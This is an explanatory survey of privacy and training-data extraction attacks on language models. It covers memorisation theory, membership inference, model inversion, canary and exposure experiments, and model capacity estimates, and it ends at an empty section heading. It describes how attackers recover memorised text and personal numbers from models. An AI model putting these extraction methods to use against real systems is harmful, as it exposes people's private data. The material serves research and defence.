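# What language models leak: privacy and extraction attacks on next-token prediction systems

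## How next-token prediction works and what an attacker can learn

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. It can write by picking one word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which their developers train on web pages, books and computer code, often trillions of words. Most of what these models write is new, but occasionally the output matches a passage of the training text word for word, which may be a page from a novel or a person's name and telephone number.

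Attackers can use suitable prompts to recover stored passages, and can use statistics to try to work out whether a particular document was in the training data. Security researchers first studied this as a privacy problem, and copyright lawyers took it up later. In their law-review article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI.

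### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These estimates are determined by the model's weights, or parameters, which are a large collection of numbers. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, a model given the words "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

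The model outputs only that list of probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token from the list. The program then adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. The rule is often a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the few dozen most likely tokens, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so its output for a given prompt stays the same from run to run, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. The weights do not change between runs under either rule.

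Training sets the weights. At each position in a training passage, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ the total penalty, or loss, is

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "after". With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61, a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, and certainty costs nothing. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of text.

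This formula rewards memorising a sentence in the same way that it rewards learning grammar. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, points out that the "optimal" solution is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models fall far short of that, and their average loss on training text is nearly the same as on new text. But an average can hide a small number of passages with exceptionally low loss, which are the ones an attacker wants. Many people missed this for years and took the similar averages to mean that large models did not leak.

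Older papers, including that one, call this kind of training unsupervised because nobody labels the web pages. But each prediction does have a right answer, which is the next token in the text, so a document of 1,000 tokens provides 999 training examples. Many researchers therefore prefer the term self-supervised, which Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) use in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. Taking the answers from the text creates a privacy problem, because a model that learned them all perfectly would have learned the documents themselves, whereas an image classifier that learned all its training answers would have learned only a long list of labels such as "cat" and "dog".

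### A passage of fifty tokens

A passage's generation probability is the chance that a model produces it after a given prompt. It equals the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage (a sentence or two of English) a probability of 0.2, the probability of generating the whole passage is 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. A probability of 0.2 per token is respectable for a vocabulary of many thousands, but a machine drawing a billion continuations a second for the age of the universe would have only about one chance in 200 million of producing the passage. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of generating the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, so an attacker who draws repeatedly needs fewer than two tries on average.

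In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that if each token has a probability of 0.9, a model will produce a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time, or one try in 200, and a 100-token passage 0.0027% of the time. Reciting a passage therefore requires a probability close to 1 for almost every token. This does happen with ordinary prose. They measured a probability of about 35% that a version of Meta's first Llama model would generate one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so producing it should take fewer than three tries on average.

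Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces the passage every time in the 0.99 case. It can also reproduce the 0.2 passage, provided that no other token's probability exceeds 0.2 at any step. A single greedy output therefore shows whether the model reproduces the passage, but not how close it was to the opposite result. Researchers who have the weights can avoid sampling by running the passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token.

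### Four terms

A model has memorised a training passage when it has encoded that specific passage. It then gives the passage a higher probability than general predictability can explain. High probability alone does not show memorisation, because a model can give a very high probability to the numbers from one to fifty, written in order, without having stored any particular document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each suspect passage with similar text that was not in the training data.

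Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a sharply peaked distribution, like a die weighted to land on 3 in 95% of throws. The peak can also cover a cluster of near-copies that differ by a comma or a spelling. They contrast two novels from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Given the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it produced a plausible thriller that was not Kadrey's text, but that named the hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had retained facts about the book, though this procedure found no stored sentences. Satvaty and colleagues also treat factual recall and word-for-word storage as separate matters, and only word-for-word storage counts as memorisation here.

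Extraction is deliberate prompting that makes a model output memorised training text. Regurgitation is any output of memorised training text, whether or not the user intended it, so every successful extraction is also a regurgitation. These definitions follow Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), although some writers use "regurgitation" only for accidental cases. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the model stores the text during training, and an attacker's prompt only retrieves what the weights already contain.

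Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A text can be in the training data without being memorised, as may largely be the case with *Sandman Slim*. But a memorised text must have been in the training data, unless near-duplicates count as different texts. Valid extraction is therefore evidence of both membership and memorisation. A failed extraction proves very little, because the passage may be absent from the training data, present but not memorised, or memorised in a way that the chosen prompts did not reach.

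Research usage is less settled than these four definitions suggest. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions of memorisation, some of which require an exact match while others accept a near match. One of them, counterfactual memorisation, measures how much the model's predictions for a passage change when that passage is left out of training. It comes closest to measuring the passage's own contribution, but it requires training extra models, which is very expensive at the size of a modern chatbot.

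### From classifiers to text predictors

Privacy attacks on machine learning predate chatbots, and the best-known early ones targeted classifiers. A classifier takes a detailed input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a list, often with a confidence score for each label.

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes how an attacker can use those scores to reconstruct faces from face-recognition models. The attacker knows a person's name and can submit images to the model. The attack adjusts an image step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name, until a recognisable face appears. When the researchers asked online workers to pick the person out of a line-up, skilled workers succeeded close to 95% of the time for one type of model, and less often for two others. This technique,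 called model inversion, produces a likeness of the person rather than a photograph from the training set.

Membership inference started with the narrower aim of determining whether a given record was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built imitation models whose training sets they knew, and recorded how the confidence scores differed between records inside and outside those sets. They then trained a classifier to recognise the same difference in the target model's scores. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for a model built with Google's service and 74% for one built with Amazon's. Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already holds the record. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease,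 knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

Both attacks used the scores. According to *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), most membership attacks of that period assumed access to at least part of a model's confidence scores. Fredrikson and colleagues found that just rounding the scores could greatly weaken model inversion.

An attacker doesn't have to reconstruct training data from a text predictor's output, because the output can itself be training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that a generative model's outputs are the same kind of thing as its training examples, and for a language model both are text. A provider can round or withhold the model's probabilities, but it can't withhold the text, because that is what customers use the model for. In a 2025 essay, Carlini, the first-named author of the GPT-2 study, describes GPT-2 producing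 text that appears verbatim in its training data when given no meaningful input, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

Membership inference, the older style of attack, also applies to language models, and it gives the attacker more scores to use because the model computes a new set at every token. Extraction adds a difficulty. The attacker must work out which parts of the generated text are training data and which are invented, whereas an attacker using membership inference on a classifier already has the record to test. A generated telephone number, for example, can look real and belong to nobody. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as one of two main obstacles in earlier work, along with the choice of prompts.

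### What the attacker has

Someone using a chatbot through its normal interface gets only text. They can ask the same question many times and compare the answers, which is enough for some attacks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), for example, presents a membership test that uses only the model's written output.

Some programming interfaces also return probabilities, perhaps only for the few most likely tokens at each step. An attacker with these can begin to tell a 0.99 passage from a 0.2 passage before either appears in full. Papers label this kind of access inconsistently, so two studies of "black-box" attacks may assume attackers with quite different powers. *Spore* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, calls access with probabilities "gray-box" and access without them "black-box". Carlini and colleagues used "black-box"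 for an attacker who could compute the probability of any sequence.

An attacker has full access to an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one of Meta's Llama models can compute the exact probability that it generates any given passage, choose the decoding rule, and inspect the network's internals. No provider monitors the queries or filters the output.

Attackers also differ in whether they have access to the training data. Nasr and colleagues call a passage *discoverably* memorised if the model completes it when given its true opening from the training set, and *extractably* memorised if an attacker without the training set can construct a prompt that produces it. Tests for discoverable memorisation aim to establish an upper limit on what an outsider could recover. But some outsiders also have true openings. A publisher has the opening of its own book, and someone who has seen the first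 lines of a confidential letter can use them to try to recover the rest.

The kind of model matters as much as the kind of access. A base model has been trained only to predict text and will continue whatever it receives, so it is easy to test by giving it the true opening of a passage. Developers turn base models into chat models by training them further on conversations and human preferences, and a chat model may comment on an opening sentence instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues conclude from their work on ChatGPT that this extra training does not eliminate memorisation. The finished chatbot also has further layers, such as filters on prompts and answers, which may block a passage that the model has memorised. A high extraction rate in a base model therefore shows what the weights contain, but not how often a chatbot's customers would encounter the same text.

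### Recall, copying and retrieval

A chatbot can output a private document word for word without having memorised it. Many products search the web or a company's files and place the results in the model's input, and the model copies from there. The input can also include saved details from earlier conversations and the developer's hidden instructions. The attack in *Spore*, for example, obtains personal details from an agent's working memory, not from training data.

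The remedy for a leak depends on where the leaked text came from. An administrator can delete a file from a document store or restrict who can retrieve it, but neither step affects a passage in the model's weights, which stays there until the developer changes the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore argues that a privacy evaluation must specify where the data is stored. It adds that access controls on retrieval do not protect a secret placed in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

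A careless experimenter can also mistake copying from the prompt for memorisation. In a deliberately absurd test, Cooper and colleagues told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, to repeat passages given in the prompt. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both groups at the same rate, so its success with training passages was no evidence of memorisation. To isolate recall, an investigator can use a prompt that does not contain the text in question, and either switch off web search and saved memory or run downloaded weights on a private machine.

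### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied leakage from several directions, and each kind of evidence answers a different question.

- Mathematical theory: does accurate prediction require a model to store some of its training data?
- Experiments with planted text: how does storage depend on things the experimenter controls, such as how often a passage occurs?
- Studies of the model's interior: when during training does storage happen, and where in the network?
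- Extraction from open-weight models: how much training text can someone with the weights recover, and from which works?
- Comparison with text outside the training data: would the model have predicted the passage anyway?
- Membership tests: was a given document in the training data?
- Attacks on commercial chatbots and searches of their logs: does stored text get through a finished product, and does it appear when nobody is attacking?
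- Attempts to recover personal information: can an attacker obtain true details about a particular person?
- Trials of defences: how much leakage does a measure prevent, and what does it cost in accuracy or computing time?

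## Theoretical reasons for a text predictor to store its training data

Lowering the training loss is the same task as compressing the training text. Arithmetic coding uses a model's token probabilities to encode a passage in almost exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. This quantity is also the model's loss on the passage, measured in bits.

Encoding the 50-token passage from the previous section takes about 116 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 0.2, and less than one bit if it gives each token 0.99. Memorising the passage therefore saves about 115 bits each time it occurs in the training data. If it occurs on a thousand web pages, the saving is 115,000 bits, although the model has to store it only once. Space in the weights is limited (about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, by one measurement), so the passages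 most worth storing are those that recur often and that general patterns predict badly. Storing the numbers from one to fifty would save almost nothing, because the general pattern of counting already predicts them well.

This calculation does not distinguish a common idiom from a much-copied news article. Yet most people would say a model has learned English if it completes "at the end of the" with "day", but has copied the article if it recites the text.

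Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, try to draw the line with a second model, which serves as a reference for what is generally predictable. They estimate the unintended memorisation of a passage x as

−log p_ref(x) + log max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)}

which is the number of bits that the model under test saves beyond the reference. Their example of text that should not count is a question asking for 2¹⁰⁰ followed by its 31-digit answer, because a model that can do arithmetic has no need to store the digits. The result depends on the choice of reference. In their experiments on real text, the reference model's training data included all of the smaller model's, so an article that both models had memorised would not count either. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adds that a model can also beat its reference through a better grasp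 of reusable patterns, so a saving of this kind does not prove memorisation.

Code length explains why storing training text lowers the loss on that text. But developers want accurate predictions on new text, and storing something that occurred only once seems unlikely to help enough with that to justify the space.

### Examples that occur once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorizing training data is often useful. The paper is about classifiers, which commonly give the right label for 95–100% of their training examples but only 50–80% of new ones. They even fit mislabelled training examples. Standard theory treats this as overfitting, which good training methods should suppress.

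Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to turn up again in a test of similar size. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will probably never return. A learning algorithm that has seen one example of each cannot tell them apart, so it has to fit both kinds or lose accuracy on the first. The central inequality is

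error of the algorithm ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the sample. If α stands for the frequency of a subpopulation and E for the average over the possible frequencies,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Suppose 1,000 samples contain 200 singletons, 100 from subpopulations that each make up one-thousandth of the data and 100 from subpopulations that each make up one-millionth. Then τ₁ is about 0.0005, and an algorithm that gets all 200 wrong has an error rate at least 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1, or ten percentage points, above the best achievable. Almost all of that gap comes from the 100 singletons in the more common subpopulations. If there were two equally likely labels, an algorithm that guessed would get half of the singletons right, and the gap would be five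 points. The example assumes that the labels are correct, that the other 800 samples don't help predict a singleton's label, and that an algorithm that gets a singleton wrong also gets the rest of its subpopulation wrong.

Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons, meaning each is the only sample from its subpopulation. In a ten-class problem, the best achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit the singletons has an error about seven percentage points higher.

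The argument depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that without them, ignoring singletons adds almost nothing to the error. If all 200 singletons in the small example came from one-in-a-million subpopulations, ignoring them would raise the error by 0.02 of a percentage point.

Experimental support for the theory comes mostly from work on images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image training sets significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many unusual test images on which the model's accuracy depended on a single similar training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test the theory on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data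 Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

All of this concerns labels, and Feldman's test for a memorised label is counterfactual in the sense of the previous section. A text predictor's labels are the text itself, so a model that memorised every label in a passage would have memorised the passage. But the inequality doesn't require a model to memorise every label. Many tokens in a rare document follow from grammar, so a model can predict them without having seen the document.

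### Storing whole examples, errors included

Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result about the content of the examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* One of their tasks is a simplified form of text prediction. Each document in a collection is a string of d random bits. A training example gives a document's number and a copy of its opening. The copy stops at a random point, and each bit in it has a small chance of being wrong. After training on n such examples, the model receives a new faulty opening and has to predict the next bit.

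If there are as many documents as examples, all equally common, then about 37% of the examples are singletons, meaning that the algorithm sees no other copy of that document. For any algorithm whose error comes close enough to the best achievable, the theorem gives

I(X; M | P) ≥ (1 − o(1)) · H(X_S | P)

Here X is the training data, X_S its singletons, M the finished model and P a full description of the true documents. The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that someone who already knows every true document gains about the training data from the model. The right-hand side includes that person's uncertainty about the singletons, and its o(1) term shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Because this person already knows the documents, the uncertainty is mainly about which bits were copied wrongly. A nearly optimal model therefore encodes almost all of the singletons' copying errors,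 even though they are useless for prediction.

The proof first shows that an algorithm can be nearly optimal overall only if it is nearly optimal on the singletons. It then treats each singleton as a two-player game. Alice holds the only training copy of a document and sends Bob a single message, which represents the trained model. Bob holds a different opening of the same document and must predict its next bit. If Alice's copy reaches that far, Bob's best answer is the bit at that position in her copy. Alice does not know where Bob's opening stops, so her message must let him recover whichever bit he needs, which takes about as many bits as the copy itself. She cannot leave out the errors either, because with one copy she cannot tell which bits are wrong.

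Suppose that each document has 1,000 bits and that copying corrupts 5% of them. An average training copy then has about 500 bits with 25 errors, and recording where the errors are takes roughly 140 bits. The paper's general formula implies that, at this corruption rate and for long documents, the guarantee that a model stores copying errors disappears once the model's error rate exceeds the best achievable by about 0.75 of a percentage point. A model one percentage point worse than the best must still encode nearly two-thirds of the bits in its singletons, but the theorem no longer shows that any of this information is irrelevant detail.

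A second task in the paper is classification. Each class has a few fixed features among many random ones, and an algorithm with one example of a class cannot tell which features are fixed. The researchers trained small neural networks and simpler classifiers on artificial data of this kind, then attacked them using only their outputs. On average they recovered more than 97% of the bits in the singletons. The theorems do not guarantee this, because they concern how much information a model contains, not whether anyone could extract it efficiently.

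An accurate model has to store unique examples from small groups, including their peculiarities, and these are the examples most likely to be sensitive. Training with differential privacy caps the influence of each example, so it must reduce accuracy on tasks that require storing such examples.

### From random bits to web pages

Both theorems are about constructed data, and web text differs from it in ways that mostly weaken the conclusion. Random bits cannot be compressed, so an algorithm has to store them in full or lose them. English documents share many patterns, so a model can predict much of a page it has never seen. Brown and colleagues also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. They expect weaker but still meaningful results without that assumption. According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear how far such settings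 carry over to more typical datasets.

Feldman's argument assumes that the algorithm has no information about how common a particular singleton is, apart from the general spread of frequencies. Real text may break this assumption. For example, a national helpline's telephone number and a private person's number may each occur once in the training data. The helpline number is far more likely to appear in new text, and the surrounding words usually identify it. A model that used those words could store the helpline number and skip the private one with little loss of accuracy. The theorem does not rule this out, but it does not show that ordinary training achieves it.

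A text predictor has to store some information because it cannot derive everything from rules. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example of English verbs, where a model can derive "jumped" from a rule but has to memorize "went". It also has to memorize names, dates and capitals. A model can store all of these without keeping the training sentences in which they appeared.

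The theorems also don't explain how much training data real models store. They apply to algorithms whose error is close to the best achievable, and nobody knows what that error is for web text. They also don't explain the most striking case in the previous section, the near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. Many websites quote and copy the novel, so it is far from a singleton, and code length explains its storage much better.

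### More examples, less storage

Brown and colleagues point out that their guarantee depends on singletons. With N documents and somewhat more than N log N examples, there are probably none left, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) works out what happens as the number of examples grows toward that point.

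In the basic problem, a model must decide whether a new point belongs to a cluster, given n examples from the cluster, each with d features. The analysis measures excess memorisation, the information the model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the cluster itself. Two members of a cluster resemble each other only weakly, so most of what the model records about one doesn't help it classify the next. If a fraction ρ of the recorded information carries over to a new point, the model must record at least 1/ρ bits for each useful one. With one example, ρ is about 1/d, so the model has to record on the order of d bits, which is roughly the whole example.

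With more examples, the algorithm can average out the random detail and keep fewer features of each example. For clusters with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, the required excess falls as d/n, so ten examples cut it to about a tenth. In the classification task of Brown and colleagues, it falls as d/2²ⁿ, so each additional example divides it by four. In a version with yes-or-no features, it almost vanishes once n passes roughly √d · log d. These rates ignore constant and logarithmic factors, and simple algorithms come close to achieving them.

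Adding data reduces the number of singletons faster than it reduces the need to store training data. If the data contains k equally common clusters and about k log k examples, nearly every cluster has several examples, but the total that an accurate model must store can still be as large as the training set, up to logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models by observing that a model represents similar contexts as nearby points, so text also forms clusters, many of them rare. This is a reason to expect the same trade-off in language models, but it does not prove that they have it.

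*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, October 2025) appears to contradict all this, concluding that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. It responds to a 2024 result by Attias and colleagues on a different family of problems, stochastic convex optimisation. For any learning algorithm, the paper constructs a substitute that reduces the finished model to far fewer dimensions and rounds its numbers. The substitute does not memorise, and its generalisation error is comparable.

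Most of the disagreement comes from how the papers define two terms. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines generalisation error as the gap between a model's loss on training data and its loss on new data. A model that ignored its training data would have no gap on average, but it would be useless. Brown and colleagues require low error on new data, which is a stronger demand. The 2026 paper also defines memorisation differently, as an observer's ability to tell training examples from fresh ones, as in membership inference. Its results therefore don't contradict the earlier theorems, but they do support its warning against interpreting the necessity of memorisation too broadly.

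The trade-off is compatible with the code-length argument, in which repetition makes storage more worthwhile, because the additional examples in these theorems are independent, like ten different articles about the same small town. Ten identical copies of one article give an algorithm nothing to average, because each repeats the same details, and every copy adds to the bits saved by storing it. Theory therefore gives separate reasons to store text that is the only example of its kind and text that recurs word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) calls the memorisation of rare sequences recollection and that of duplicated ones recitation. How many copies a real model needs before it can recite a passage is an empirical question.

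## Experiments that plant known text in the training data

It is hard to measure how many copies of a passage a model needs to memorize it if the model was trained on the open web. A researcher would have to search trillions of words for every copy, including those that differ by a comma, and then estimate how well the model would have predicted the passage without any of them. Planting text avoids both problems. The experimenter inserts a chosen passage a known number of times before training starts, then tests the finished model. If the passage is a random number, knowledge of language doesn't help to predict it, so a model that reliably does better than chance must have stored it. If the passage is ordinary prose, the experimenter can randomly choose which passages to insert and keep the others as a control group.

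### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard form of this experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, two years before the GPT-2 study. They called the planted secrets canaries. In one test, they added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 MB of financial news and trained a network on the result. The network had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorize all of the news text, but when they gave it the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the other six digits.

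A test like this shows only success or failure. To detect partial storage as well, the researchers compared the canary with all the secrets they could have planted but did not. They ordered every possible secret by the probability the model gave it, found the canary's rank in that list, and computed

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. If the model ranks the planted number first, log₂ of its rank is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20 bits. In the middle of the list it is 1 bit, and a number that nobody planted is as likely to rank above that point as below it. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need to find the planted number.

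In one run the canary was "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked it first among the billion candidates, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit. But the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit. High exposure means that a patient attacker who can see probabilities could find the secret, but an ordinary user would not necessarily come across it.

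To confirm that such an attack works, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that always extends the most probable partial number first. It found a fully memorised canary after about 100,000 queries, whereas trying every number would have taken a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Exposure can exceed 30 here because the researchers estimated it from a curve fitted to a sample of alternatives. The curve also helps to distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

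The network memorized the canary while it was still getting better at predicting new text, so training for too long does not explain the memorization. In one experiment, the canary's exposure reached 3 after one pass over the data and 8 after three. In another, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on new text was lowest.

Memorisation depended heavily on the size of the training data. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary after four insertions. Smart Compose, Google's e-mail completion system, was trained on billions of word sequences, and a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the search to find it. Canaries as rare as one in a billion showed no measurable memorisation.

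Artificial secrets might be easier for a model to store than real ones, so the researchers also trained models on the e-mails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had released. They then looked for credit card and social security numbers that the employees had typed themselves, and recovered three of the ten numbers.

### Training with and without a document

For ordinary prose, which is partly predictable, researchers can measure counterfactual memorisation instead. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's score as

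mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training set] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training set]

Here f is a trained model, M(f, x) is the share of tokens in document x that f predicts correctly, and E is the average over many models trained on random selections of documents. If models trained on an article predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 40%, the article scores 0.3.

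Zhang and colleagues took three collections of about two million documents each and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the collection. Comparing two single runs for each document would have taken much more compute and shown mostly noise.

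The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, pages that mix languages, and a news item printed entirely in capitals, which scored 0.65. Reports of particular events came next, with a story about a Texas student's suspension scoring 0.28. Stock option notices that a website generated from a template scored less than 0.04, because a model could learn the template from the other notices. Some badly garbled pages also scored low, because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

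About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the counterfactual memorisation score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Leaving out one copy changes little when the model still trains on the rest, so this result is consistent with the usual finding that repetition increases memorisation. An article that appears on a thousand websites can score close to zero even if every model recites it. Counterfactual memorisation therefore detects what Eichin and colleagues call recollection, the storage of rare text, and largely misses recitation.

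The scores do not carry over directly to modern models. Each of these models had about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over its data, although it began to overfit at around the fifth. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. On the news collection, the models correctly predicted 48% of the tokens in their training documents and 31% in new ones, so even an average document scored about 0.17.

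### How much a model can hold

To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carries 704. Knowing one string does not help to predict another, so if the trained model can be used to encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference is the amount of information it has stored about that string.

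As the researchers added strings, the total amount a model stored rose until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits. That averages roughly 250 of the 704 bits in each string for 100,000 strings, but only 25 for a million. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of each parameter but raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

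The project covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from models with no more than about 20 million. The researchers used the largest models to check a formula for membership inference. The same pattern appeared with real web text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the amount stored per passage fell as the training set grew, and predictions on new text began to improve. One explanation is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to rely on what the passages have in common.

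Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token, so a 50-token passage would get a tenth of a bit on average, far less than is needed to recite it.

But a model's capacity can be spread unevenly over its training data. In the example from the previous section, storing about 115 bits turned a 50-token passage from practically unobtainable into likely output. With 28.8 billion bits, a model could store 250 million such passages, which would make up less than 0.1% of its training data. Even if it stored nothing about the rest, the average would still be 0.002 bits per token. At the same rate, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about 230,000 bits, less than one part in 100,000 of the capacity.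 The capacity actually available for passages is smaller, because the weights must also hold grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

Other experiments produced different constants. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string test on models that had already learned to predict text. They retrained either all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that people often share as a separate file. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used strings of 100 random bits and repeated some of them far more often than others. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer models to give random labels to short inputs.

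| Study | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings, training from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, retraining all weights of a small model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same strings, training only an adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits with uneven repetition | 0.5 to 1 |
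| Song and Ye | Random labels | About 0.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues counted a string only once the model predicted 90% of its bits, while the token-string experiments also counted partial storage. Readings also depended on training time, and Tan and colleagues got readings 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.1 or 2.0 bits per parameter, depending on the type of layer they were in.

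Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier studies found storage growing only in proportion to model size because the models were trained too briefly and tuned poorly. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100. In their own experiments, they trained models on random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France), showing each fact up to 40,000 times. For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn them all. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. The width needed grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, from 45 facts up to 49,920, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts a model could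 hold.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the parameter count in Basareh and colleagues leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for every name and relation, which in their design grows with the number of facts. Exponential growth also has to stop eventually, since a 16-bit parameter cannot store more than 16 bits. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the constants in the table above imply averages from about 0.0003 to 0.002 bits per token, and the argument about uneven storage holds across that range. Even an adapter has room for private data. One with 40 million parameters, a plausible size for a 7-billion-parameter model, could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data at 2 bits per parameter.

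### Planted passages in larger models

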